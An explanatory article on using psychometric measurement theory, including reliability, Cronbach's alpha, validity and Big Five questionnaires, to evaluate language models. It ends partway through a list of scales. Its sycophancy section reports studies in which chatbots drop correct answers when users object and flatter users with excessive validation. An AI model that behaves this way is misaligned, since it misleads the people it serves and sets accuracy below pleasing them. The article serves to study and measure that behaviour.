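# Applying the Measurement Theory of the Social Sciences to Language Models

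## Psychological measurement and language models: the basics

Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, values and intelligence. Its usual tools are questionnaires and ability tests, and over about a century psychologists have developed ways to judge whether a test score means what it appears to mean. More recently, researchers have applied these methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. In a typical study, researchers give a model a personality questionnaire written for people and score its answers as they would a person's.

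Researchers were applying psychological tests to machines before language models existed. In 1964 Thomas Evans wrote a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests, and by the early 2000s "psychometric AI" meant the attempt to build systems that excel on every established test of mental ability. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review the newer work in *Large language model psychometrics*. They see it as borrowing methods from psychology and do not assume that models have experiences. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to much of this borrowing because psychologists calibrated the human tests on people, so a model's score may not measure the same trait, or any trait. Judging between these views requires some terms from test theory, most of which come up in scoring a single questionnaire.

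### From answers to a score

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of questionnaire items. An item is a single question or statement in a test. In the IPIP's 50-item sample questionnaire, people describe themselves as they generally are now, compared with others of the same sex and roughly the same age. They rate each statement on a five-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Ten of the statements concern extraversion, including "Am the life of the party" and "Don't talk a lot".

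The party item is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raises the extraversion score. The item about not talking is reverse-keyed, so agreement lowers it. Under IPIP's scoring rule, answers to a forward-keyed item earn from 1 point for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate", and the order is reversed for a reverse-keyed item. The scorer then adds up the points. Someone who marks "moderately accurate" for the party item (4 points) and "very inaccurate" for the item about not talking (5 points) scores 9 out of a possible 10, a very extraverted result.

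Now suppose someone else marks "very accurate" for both. That gives 5 + 1 = 6, exactly the middle of the range from 2 to 10. The two answers contradict each other, but the total doesn't show it. The full extraversion scale has five items of each kind, so anyone who gives the same answer ten times scores 30, the middle of the range from 10 to 50, whichever answer it is. Sühr and colleagues point out that an average, human-looking score is therefore weak evidence of a human-like personality.

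The items, instructions, response scale and scoring rule together make up the instrument.

### Constructs and latent variables

The 9 in the example describes two answers, and calling it a measure of extraversion adds a claim about the person who gave them. Extraversion is a construct, the attribute that a test is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A construct normally means more than any one way of detecting it. In the paper's example, a researcher who studies hunger usually means more by it than the number of hours since the last meal.

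Ye and colleagues use the word "construct" more cautiously for language models, to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. The caution is sensible, but a construct defined this way cannot explain the responses, because it is only a pattern in them. Cronbach and Meehl did allow for constructs that do little more than summarise behaviour, but even these must yield predictions about behaviour that nobody has sampled yet.

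A latent variable is the statistical counterpart of a construct. It is a quantity in a statistical model that researchers do not observe and infer from its supposed effects on answers. In the simplest version, which Sühr and colleagues also use, the answer to item *i* is

answer*ᵢ* = *bᵢ* + *λᵢ* · *ξ* + *eᵢ*

Here *ξ* is the test-taker's level of the trait, *bᵢ* is a baseline for the item, and *eᵢ* is everything else that affected the answer. The factor loading *λᵢ* is the strength of the relation between the item and the latent variable. If "Am the life of the party" has a high loading on extraversion, answers to it change a lot as extraversion rises. An item with a loading near zero carries almost no information about the trait. Researchers estimate loadings by factor analysis, in which they look for a small number of latent variables that could account for the correlations among many items.

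Researchers need separate evidence that the latent variable is the construct, though it is easy to equate the two without it. The equation may fit the answers well even if *ξ* is something other than extraversion, such as the wish to make a good impression. Using the equation also requires assuming that extraversion is a quantity, and measurement theorists still dispute whether psychological attributes are quantities at all.

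### Reliability

Classical test theory starts from the equation *X* = *T* + *E*, where *X* is the observed score, *T* is the true score and *E* is the error. In *Part II*, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) describe the true score as the average a person would get over hypothetical independent repetitions of the same test, and the error as the difference between that average and the score on one occasion. The word "true" is misleading because *T* is an average of scores, not the real amount of a trait such as extraversion, and it is specific to one person, one test and one set of conditions. If a badly worded item misleads someone in the same way every time, the mistake becomes part of *T*, not *E*.

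Reliability is the consistency of scores. Formally, it is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

reliability = variance of *T* / variance of *X*

Suppose a group's true scores have a variance of 36 and the errors have a variance of 9. The observed variance is 45 and the reliability is 36/45 = 0.80. If the same questionnaire is given to a group of very similar people, whose true scores have a variance of only 3, and the error variance stays at 9, the reliability falls to 3/12 = 0.25. So a reliability coefficient describes a test in a particular group. Anyone who reports one for language models has to decide what the group is, which is not obvious.

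Psychologists can't repeat a questionnaire many times on the same person without the person remembering earlier answers, so they estimate reliability indirectly. They give the test again some weeks later, have several raters score the same material, or check how well the items agree with one another. Cortina (1993) stresses in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?* that these methods pick up different sources of error. Good agreement among items, for example, is no evidence that scores will be stable from one month to the next.

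### Cronbach's alpha

For agreement among items, the usual coefficient is Cronbach's alpha. The 1951 article that gave it this name had more than 51,000 citations by May 2021, by Sijtsma and Pfadt's count. In its standardised form,

alpha = *k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is their mean correlation, after reversal of the reverse-keyed items. Take 10 items with a mean correlation of 0.3. Alpha is 3 / 3.7 = 0.81. This is a realistic case: IPIP lists a 10-item scale for industriousness with exactly these values. Now take 60 items with a mean correlation of 0.1. Alpha is 6 / 6.9 = 0.87.

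Two items that correlate at 0.1 share only one per cent of their variance, yet sixty such items can have a higher alpha than ten items that correlate much more strongly. If the items share a weak common cause, summing sixty of them averages out much of the noise. But researchers often treat any alpha above 0.70 as adequate without considering how many items the scale has, which Cortina considers a clear misuse of alpha.

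Alpha depends on test length and the mean correlation between items, but not on how those correlations are spread, so very different tests can have the same alpha. Cortina compares two four-item tests. In one, every pair of items correlates at 0.30. In the other, the items form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.70 within each pair and 0.10 across them. Alpha is 0.63 for both, although the second looks much like two short tests combined. In another of Cortina's cases, twelve items fall into two unrelated groups, with correlations of 0.70 within each group, and alpha is still 0.85.

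Real scales have the same problem in a milder form. IPIP's 20-item conscientiousness scale combines the industriousness items with ten about orderliness. The mean correlation between items drops to 0.22, but alpha rises to 0.84, higher than for either half. A high alpha does not show that a test measures one thing, so alpha cannot settle whether conscientiousness is one trait or two.

Alpha also does not identify what the items share. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of data interpretation in which scores depended strongly on a tendency to choose "probably true" over "certainly true". This is a response bias, a systematic tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of content. Such a bias can make items correlate just as a trait would, which raises alpha. Cortina concludes that a researcher with a good alpha knows that the test measures something consistently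 but still has to find out what it measures.

### Validity

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports the meaning that someone gives to a score, and psychologists distinguish several kinds. Content validity concerns how well the items cover the construct. An extraversion test that asked only about parties would miss much of the trait. Criterion validity concerns how well scores relate to outcomes that theory links to the construct, such as how much people talk in a group discussion. It is called predictive validity if the outcome comes later and concurrent validity if researchers record it at about the same time as the test. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same construct, such as ratings by friends, and discriminant validity if they differ from measures of other constructs. An extraversion score that rose and fell with vocabulary size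 would lack discriminant validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies these terms to the benchmarks that developers use to compare language models.

Construct validity covers the whole question of whether a test measures the construct. The term came from a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. The answer was easy for some tests, such as a block-sorting test used to select workers, because the employer can check the scores against the workers' later performance and need not care what the test measures. Personality tests had no such standard. A psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity", for example, may be no better a measure of it than the test itself. Cronbach, a committee member, and Meehl, who had helped to formulate the idea in a subcommittee, published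 the full account in 1955.

Their solution was to validate a test and a theory together. A construct gets its meaning from what they called a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some point, to things people can observe. They give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class, anxiety becomes the better interpretation, though no single correlation proves it. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the design of the experiment may be at fault, so the researcher has to decide which to revise and then collect new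 data.

A test can support some conclusions and not others. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and the professional standards for testing in the United States later adopted this view. The 2014 edition of the standards defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and it treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. AERA and NCME, the American associations for educational research and for measurement in education, discussed a revision of that edition with their members in 2026. Under this definition, decades of evidence that a questionnaire works for people support an interpretation of people's scores, but do not by themselves show that the same interpretation holds for a language model's scores.

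### The Big Five

Many of the questionnaires that researchers have given to language models measure the Big Five, a model of human personality with five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. (IPIP's questionnaire scores neuroticism in the opposite direction, as emotional stability.) John (2008) recounts how psychologists from the 1920s and 1930s onward extracted all the words relevant to personality from dictionaries, reasoning that people will have coined words for the differences among them that matter socially. Later researchers cut thousands of words down to workable lists, collected people's ratings of themselves and others, and ran factor analyses, which repeatedly produced five factors. Some studies, several of them in languages other than English, find six, and a rival model, HEXACO, includes a trait of honesty-humility.

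Factor analysis depends on differences between people, because it works on correlations and items can correlate only where test-takers differ. If everybody were equally talkative, the items about talking would correlate with nothing and no extraversion factor would appear, no matter how much everybody talked. The Big Five therefore describes how people vary, not the mechanisms inside one person, and its derivation doesn't guarantee that the same five dimensions would distinguish one chatbot from another.

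The questionnaires therefore also depend on a population. According to Sühr and colleagues, psychologists posit the traits, write items, give them to a sample of the people the test is for (for example, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89), estimate the loadings, and replace weak items until the results hold up. They score individuals only after completing these steps. Using the test on a new group requires evidence of measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers regardless of their group.

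### What a language model does with an item

A language model receives the questionnaire item as part of a prompt, the text that a user or researcher enters. The prompt might contain the instructions, the statement "Am the life of the party", the five options numbered 1 to 5, and a request to reply with a number. The model then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For example, the tokens "1" to "5" might get probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20.

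A researcher can turn these probabilities into an answer in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "4". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "4" comes up in 45 per cent of runs and "1" in 5 per cent. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them as they are, 0.5 raises the chance of a "4" to about 69 per cent, and 2 lowers it to about 32 per cent. A researcher with access to the probabilities can instead average the possible answers, weighted by probability, which gives 3.65. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the final probabilities also depend on that text, because it becomes part of the context.

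The kind of model also matters. A base model has had only the first phase of training, in which it learns to continue text from books, websites and other sources. Given a questionnaire item, it may answer with a number or continue with another item, as a web page listing the questionnaire would. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback on its output. Nearly all public chatbots are of this kind, and Ye and colleagues note that most evaluation research concentrates on them.

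Either kind will also respond to a persona prompt, which tells the model to play a character. Adding "You are a shy librarian who avoids parties" before the same item may shift probability from "4" towards "1" without changing the model itself. Smaller changes can matter too. According to IPIP, the order of the items and the number of response options make little difference to people's results. But Ye and colleagues report that language models are so sensitive to prompts and context that the usual assumption of a stable trait is harder to defend.

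The classical equation defines a person's true score through repetitions that can only be imagined. A researcher can actually run these repetitions on a language model by giving it the same item a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, and averaging the answers. Under greedy decoding, one run is enough, since every run should give the same answer and the error *E* is zero. But the resulting true score belongs to one model with one prompt and one set of sampling settings. A model that is perfectly consistent under those conditions may still answer quite differently if the instructions are reworded.

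## The argument for transferring measurement theory

Psychologists developed their methods for people. The case for using them on language models anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many claims about language models concern attributes that are abstract and contested, such as reasoning, bias or agreeableness.
2. Measurement theory is a general account of how to infer such attributes from observations.
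3. Nothing in the formal part of the theory requires the test-taker to be human.
4. So researchers can use measurement theory on language models.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, defend the first two premises. They observe that social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring contested concepts such as ideology, democracy and media bias, and that evaluating generative AI is much the same kind of task. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, act on the conclusion, describing their study as one that "translates established measurement theory" from the social sciences to "the fledgling science of LLMs" (large language models).

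Some claims about a model don't involve a contested attribute. A company that only wants software to sort invoices can count how many the software sorts correctly. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, considers task performance a perfectly good measure when the task is the system's whole purpose. But some claims that look like plain counting do involve contested concepts. Wallach and colleagues give the example of regurgitation, a system's reproduction of pieces of its training data. Before counting, someone has to decide whether 30 copied tokens are enough or 50 are needed, whether a translation is a near copy, and whether to include only passages an attacker could extract efficiently. These choices matter in disputes over copyright and privacy.

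The third premise is correct, since the trait level *ξ* in the latent-variable equation could belong to a person, a school or a program. But much of the theory still needs a population, human or not, because factor loadings and reliability coefficients depend on differences within a group. Sühr and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. It is unclear whether a model counts as one individual or as a population, and it is hard to say what a representative sample of models would be, since many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few pretrained ones. If models change too quickly for anyone to define a population, they write, the field will need methods that stay valid without one.

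Tests also rest on assumptions about people that aren't in any equation. In Chollet's example, nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have learned, which is evidence of a general ability to learn. A chess program's strength isn't evidence of that ability, because its programmers may have supplied the skill.

The argument therefore justifies trying the methods on models, but does not establish whether any particular test will work. Serapio-García and colleagues accept this, pointing out that a model might give agreeable answers that form no consistent pattern, or answer consistently but not behave agreeably in other tasks.

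### Instruments, constructs and methods

"Transferring measurement theory" can mean transferring an instrument, such as a Big Five questionnaire, or a construct, such as extraversion. It can also mean transferring the methods psychologists use to validate a test, including factor analysis, comparison with other measures and checks of measurement invariance.

A researcher need not transfer constructs, items and methods together. One could keep the construct of extraversion and write new items for chatbots, perhaps about how often a model asks the user a question in return. Another could keep the human items, drop extraversion, and run a factor analysis on models' answers to see which dimensions emerge. A third could take only the methods and apply them to an attribute that no human questionnaire covers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) does this, presenting a psychometrically validated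 measure of how far chatbots flatter and validate their users.

The transfer argument directly supports transferring only the methods. Its premises leave open whether models have anything like extraversion and whether "Am the life of the party" is a sensible questionnaire item to give them.

Serapio-García and colleagues apply human questionnaires, traits and testing standards to language models. They gave 18 models a 300-item IPIP inventory and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, interpreted the scores as the five human traits, and judged the results by the standards for human tests. They call the traits "synthetic" but keep their human names.

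Sühr and colleagues would apply the methods of measurement theory to models, but not the tests developed for humans. Their first objection, which they call population mismatch, is that a test's factor loadings come from a human sample and may not hold for a model. Their second, construct mismatch, would stand even if the loadings agreed, because the human trait summarises regularities in the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives. Researchers could in principle fix a population mismatch by recalibrating the test on models, but a construct mismatch calls for a different trait. They suggest that anxiety and trust may be meaningless for models, and that models may have traits worth measuring that make no sense for people.

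Wallach and colleagues want to apply the measurement methods of the social sciences to AI evaluation in general, including the measurement of harms such as stereotyping. They warn against "naïvely transferring" tests designed for humans, but allow researchers to adapt an existing instrument and validate it again for its new use.

| | Human instruments | Human constructs | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
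| Serapio-García and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as "synthetic" traits | Yes |
| Sühr and colleagues | No | Only with evidence that they apply | Yes |
| Wallach and colleagues | Only after adaptation and new validation | Depends on what the evaluation is for | Yes, for AI evaluation in general |
| Chollet | No | Broad abilities, but not psychologists' detailed list of them | Yes |

### From intelligence tests to questionnaires

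Chollet made the distinction between tests and methods in 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. Most earlier proposals were to reuse the tests. Green suggested giving machines human intelligence tests in 1964, at about the time Evans wrote a program to solve geometric analogies, and Newell suggested it again in 1973. Chollet objects that developers can work out the general solution to the tasks themselves and write it into the program, so that passing the test shows very little about the machine's own intelligence.

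Chollet proposed borrowing the principles of psychological test design. He argued that a test should measure broad abilities through a battery of tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and should meet explicit standards of reliability, validity, standardisation and freedom from bias. He would leave out psychologists' detailed taxonomy of mental abilities, which may be too centred on humans, and tests of acquired abilities such as reading. The same paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles based on these principles. "Universal Psychometrics", a related proposal by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, would extend psychological testing to animals as well as machines.

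Language models made it easy to use human tests again. A program like Evans's could attempt only the kind of problem it was written for, whereas GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could respond to any questionnaire in English. Serapio-García and colleagues knew of only one published study of personality in language models before their own. Its researchers gave GPT-3 a questionnaire for the six-trait HEXACO model and a survey of human values, and found an inconsistent pattern of answers. They also compared the correlations among GPT-3's subscores with those in human data, which is an early step in validation, but they left most of the full procedure undone.

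The field has grown considerably since. Ye, Jin and colleagues, who named it "LLM Psychometrics", review studies of personality, values, morality and political attitudes, as well as cognitive biases, empathy and reasoning. They find that researchers studying different constructs work largely separately, with different methods and different ways of checking results. Their review includes studies that only administer a scale and report the score, though they consider these of limited scientific value. The number of papers is therefore a poor guide to how well the transfer has gone, because giving a model a questionnaire is much quicker than validating the questionnaire.

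### Four levels of measurement

For researchers who want the methods without the human tests, Wallach and colleagues offer a framework adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. It has four levels:

- The **background concept** is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a term.
- The **systematised concept** is one explicit definition, with an account of which observable things to look for and how they combine.
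- The **measurement instruments** are the practical means of obtaining measurements, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules.
- The **measurements** are the resulting labels or numbers.

Researchers turn the background concept into a definition (systematisation), turn the definition into instruments (operationalisation), and use the instruments on a sample of data to get measurements (application). They also ask whether the instruments and measurements are valid (interrogation), which may lead them to change the definition.

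Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with text that demeans social groups. The researcher chooses the groups and lists linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The definition might then be the number of such patterns in an output. Operationalisation raises separate questions, such as whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers should count them. A list that omits common slurs is a fault in the definition, while a software bug that leaves one pattern out of the total is a fault in the instrument. Few people outside machine learning can assess a classifier, but members of the groups can read a list of patterns and object that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

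Machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only a general definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding and could disagree about, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

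Interrogation uses the kinds of validity that psychologists use and some less familiar ones. Face validity is whether the definition and the instrument look reasonable. Hypothesis validity is whether the measurements confirm what researchers already know about the concept. Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring, including harm to annotators who read distressing text.

All this is a lot to ask of a developer who already checks an instrument against labelled data. Wallach and colleagues reply that such a check covers only one narrow kind of validity, but they concede that getting the field to adopt the framework will be a lot of work.

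### Sycophancy at each level

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, is a broad background concept. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on it. Forty-four covered contradicting a correct answer to suit a user's error, twelve covered praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and one covered subtler deference, such as lowering standards for the user. They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. Although 94.3 per cent of the researchers agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, the reliability of a single researcher's ratings was only 0.184.

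The reliability of the average rating was 0.96, but this does not by itself show consensus. Adding raters raises the figure just as adding items raises alpha, and by the same formula: 106 × 0.184 / (1 + 105 × 0.184) = 0.96.

The choice of definition can reverse a result. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, put questions in mathematics and medicine to three models of the time and then disputed the answers. One reasonable definition of sycophancy is that the model changes its answer when the user objects. Another is that it abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. The same responses give these rates:

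| Model | Any changed answer | Correct answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 62.47% | 9.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57.44% | 18.31% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 56.71% | 14.40% |

Gemini is the most sycophantic of the three models by the broad definition and the least by the narrow one. The broad definition has some merit, because a model that gives way to every objection is deferring even when the user is right. However, it also includes models that change their answer because the user's correction is valid. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues classed a change from an incorrect to a correct position as non-sycophantic in their survey.

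The narrow rate is also flawed, because it depends on how often a model's first answers are right. Suppose two models each give way to half of all objections, whether or not their first answers were right. Model A is right at first on 80 per cent of questions and model B on 40 per cent. As a share of all questions, A abandons a correct answer in 40 per cent of cases and B in 20 per cent, so B looks half as sycophantic only because fewer of its first answers were right. Dividing by the number of initially correct answers gives 50 per cent for both. This may matter for Gemini, which went from wrong to right in about 53 per cent of cases and so had fewer correct answers to abandon. A better test of deference would compare how often a model gives way when the user is right and when the user is wrong.

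Both definitions need questions with known answers. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted a definition that would also work for personal advice, so in *Social Sycophancy* they defined sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the positive self-image a person tries to maintain in an interaction. In one example, a user has left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o commends the user's intention to clean up. To judge what is excessive, they compared models with people. Across eight models, 76 per cent of replies to open-ended questions offered emotional validation, compared with 22 per cent of human replies.

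Gemini had the lowest sycophancy in this study, in contrast with SycEval. However, Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini-1.5-Flash, while Fanous and colleagues tested Gemini-1.5-Pro. The difference could therefore come from the models as well as the definitions, so Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues are not quite right to cite it as a case of opposite rankings for the same models.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison by giving the same open models three sycophancy tests at several stages of training. The finished version of one model, SmolLM3, scored 42.6 per cent on abandoning correct answers, 91.7 per cent on siding with the user's opinions and 74.5 per cent on face preservation. These scores are hard to compare, partly because the opinion questions have two options, so a model that chose at random would side with the user about half the time.

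Changes during training are more informative. Between instruction tuning and its final version, another model, Tülu 3, abandoned correct answers less often (down from 50.9 to 45.7 per cent) but sided with the user's opinions more often (up from 84.8 to 93.5 per cent). Whether the later training made Tülu 3 more sycophantic therefore depends on the definition of sycophancy.

Even after fixing a definition, researchers must choose which system to sample. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave models both sides of the same personal conflict and counted how often a model told each party that they were not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82.3 per cent of cases through the developer interface and in 43 per cent through the public chat interface. ChatGPT's rate, by contrast, was 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat interface.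 Researchers who want to know what the public encounters therefore have to test the chat interface.

Wallach and colleagues point out that a disagreement between two sycophancy tests shows that one is faulty only if both use the same systematised concept. If the definitions differ, both tests may be working as intended. Researchers can use the framework to tell these cases apart, but not to decide which definition is right, since that depends on what the measurement is for. A developer worried about medical misinformation has good reason to count how often a model abandons correct answers. If the same developer trained a model to lower the broad rate, the model might learn to reject valid corrections.

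None of these rates requires a latent variable. Wallach and colleagues allow a concept either to cause the observations or to be defined by them, and a rate of abandoned answers is defined by the answers. The claim that a model has a sycophantic disposition, which explains its answers and will appear in other settings, is like the claims psychologists make about extraversion, and it needs much more evidence than a count.

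## Giving a personality test to a language model

Serapio-García and colleagues have made the most complete attempt so far to gather that kind of evidence for human personality traits in language models. They judged two Big Five questionnaires by the standards for human tests and compared the models' scores with what the models wrote in a different task.

Their September 2023 preprint covered five models, all from Google's PaLM family. A later version covers 18, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in December 2025 under a new title, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The published abstract reports the same three findings as the preprint. The measurements are reliable and valid for some models "under specific prompting configurations", the evidence is stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models, and prompts can shape the personality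 a model displays. The abstract's wording is more cautious than the preprint's conclusion, where the researchers wrote that they had "conclusively showed" reliability and construct validity for larger, tuned models.

The study tested 18 models, six of them base models and twelve instruction-tuned. The newest is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, so the study is better evidence about the method than about current chatbots.

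### The procedure

A questionnaire given once, with one prompt, yields a single score for each trait, and correlations can't be computed from a single score. The researchers therefore varied the prompt to get different scores. Each prompt consisted of a preamble, the item and a postamble. The preamble told the model to respond in a way that matched a short biography, gave the biography, and introduced the item with a phrase such as "Thinking about the statement". The postamble asked for a rating and listed the options. In one example, the model plays someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter, and must rate the statement "I value cooperation over competition" from 1 to 5.

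The 50 biographies came from PersonaChat, a public dataset of fictional profiles written by crowdworkers. Combining them with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the postamble gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 simulated profiles, each taking the place of one person in a human study. Each model answered 419 items under every profile, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. Of the 419 items, 300 came from the IPIP-NEO (the main questionnaire), 44 from the Big Five Inventory (BFI), and 75 from 11 scales for related attributes such as aggression.

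Many of the 1,250 profiles are nearly the same. "Considering the statement" and "Reflecting on the statement" mean much the same thing, and so do the five wordings of the postamble, so the sample is closer to 50 characters who each take the test 25 times. Serapio-García and colleagues thought the repeated biographies gave too little random variation between individuals for factor analysis. But the repetition also affects their significance tests, in which they treat the profiles as 1,250 separate observations. It is also unclear what we can learn about a model from differences between the invented characters it plays.

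For the PaLM models, the researchers could read the probability of each answer option and took the most probable one. For the other models, they used software that restricts the output to the permitted options. Both methods remove the randomness of sampling and prevent the model from declining to answer, so a chatbot that would normally reply that it doesn't go to parties has to pick a number. The researchers acknowledged that letting a model write freely might give a more realistic picture of its behaviour.

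They also presented each item separately. Some earlier studies had put a whole questionnaire into one conversation, where each answer could influence the next. With separate items, a model could not look consistent by copying its earlier answers, and the only remaining connection between answers was the prompt. If the answers to 60 extraversion items rise and fall together across the profiles, something in the prompts is moving them all in the same direction.

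### Reliability

To count as reliable, a trait score had to reach 0.70 on Cronbach's alpha, Guttman's lambda-6, and McDonald's omega. Lambda-6 reflects how well each item can be predicted from the rest, and omega uses a factor model to estimate how far the items reflect one common factor.

PaLM 62B, a base model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), clearly failed. Its alphas ranged from −0.55 for conscientiousness to 0.67 for agreeableness. Flan-PaLM 62B, the instruction-tuned version of the same model, had an alpha of 0.84 for openness and between 0.94 and 0.96 for the other four traits. The base models from Meta and Mistral did no better than PaLM, with no alpha above 0.16. But tuning was not always enough, since Mistral 7B Instruct, a small tuned model, had alphas between 0.29 and 0.53.

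A negative alpha looks odd because reliability is supposed to be a share of variance, which can't be negative. It occurs when items correlate negatively on average after the reverse-keyed ones are rescored. This can happen when some prompts lead a model to choose higher numbers for every statement.

By contrast, omega for PaLM 62B was 1.00 for all five traits. The researchers suggest that giving the same extreme answer to some items lowers alpha but not omega. Anyone who had reported only omega would have declared this model's answers perfectly reliable, so requiring a pass on all three coefficients was a good decision.

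The high alphas are also partly due to the number of items, since each IPIP-NEO trait has 60. With 60 items, the standardised formula gives an alpha of 0.75 when the mean correlation between items is only about 0.05. Flan-PaLM 8B, the smallest PaLM model, had this alpha for openness, and the researchers classed it as acceptable although the model's answers to the openness items were nearly unrelated to each other. Flan-PaLM 540B, the largest, reached 0.97 for agreeableness, which needs a mean correlation of about 0.35, so its answers to those items were consistent with each other.

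### Agreement between two tests

To test convergent validity, Serapio-García and colleagues correlated each IPIP-NEO score with the BFI score for the same trait across the 1,250 profiles. They counted an average correlation of at least 0.60 as strong. To test discriminant validity, they correlated the scores for different traits, such as extraversion on one test and agreeableness on the other, and required the same-trait correlations to be higher by at least 0.40 on average.

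| Model | Average difference | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
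| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.24 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The two tests were essentially unrelated for all six base models, with average same-trait correlations between −0.01 and 0.05. The average was 0.90 for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. The figures in the paper's appendix show that seven of the 18 models reached the discriminant threshold. These were the six in the table with a difference of 0.40 or more and Flan-PaLMChilla 62B (0.48), a PaLM model trained on more text. Four of the seven were within 0.03 of the threshold, so a slightly stricter one would have left only three.

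GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the discriminant test is needed. Its two scores for each trait, such as extraversion, agreed well on average, but scores for different traits also correlated at 0.55. Much of what the questionnaires measured was therefore common to all five traits. This common factor might be something as simple as how favourable an impression the character makes. Even for GPT-4o, the correlations between different traits averaged 0.42, although the researchers describe the Big Five in people as only weakly correlated.

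The high same-trait correlations are also easier to get than they look. The BFI has an item about being talkative, and the IPIP pool has "Don't talk a lot". A model that recognises these as opposites will give consistent answers for any character whose biography bears on talking. Several biographies do, although the researchers call them demographic descriptions. One character is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family. Another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out, and a third says that people notice how organised they are. A correlation of 0.90 shows that the model draws the same conclusions from such sentences in both questionnaires. This is a real achievement that the base models could not match, but it reflects reading comprehension at least as much as personality.

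The researchers come close to this view. They point out that reliability and validity improved with model size and instruction tuning, as did scores on reading and reasoning benchmarks, and suggest that the same mechanisms may be responsible for both improvements.

They did not require the items to form the five human factors, because they were using an existing test instead of building a new one. In an exploratory factor analysis, more than 72 per cent of the items loaded on the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, compared with less than 45 per cent for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. The factor scores did not always match the ordinary trait scores even for the best models. For GPT-4o's extraversion, the two correlated at only 0.41.

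### Comparison with related attributes

The 11 additional scales served as the test of criterion validity. For each trait, Serapio-García and colleagues chose attributes that go with it in people:

- positive and negative emotion for extraversion and neuroticism
- four kinds of aggression for agreeableness
- the values of achievement, conformity and security for conscientiousness
- two measures of creative self-image for openness

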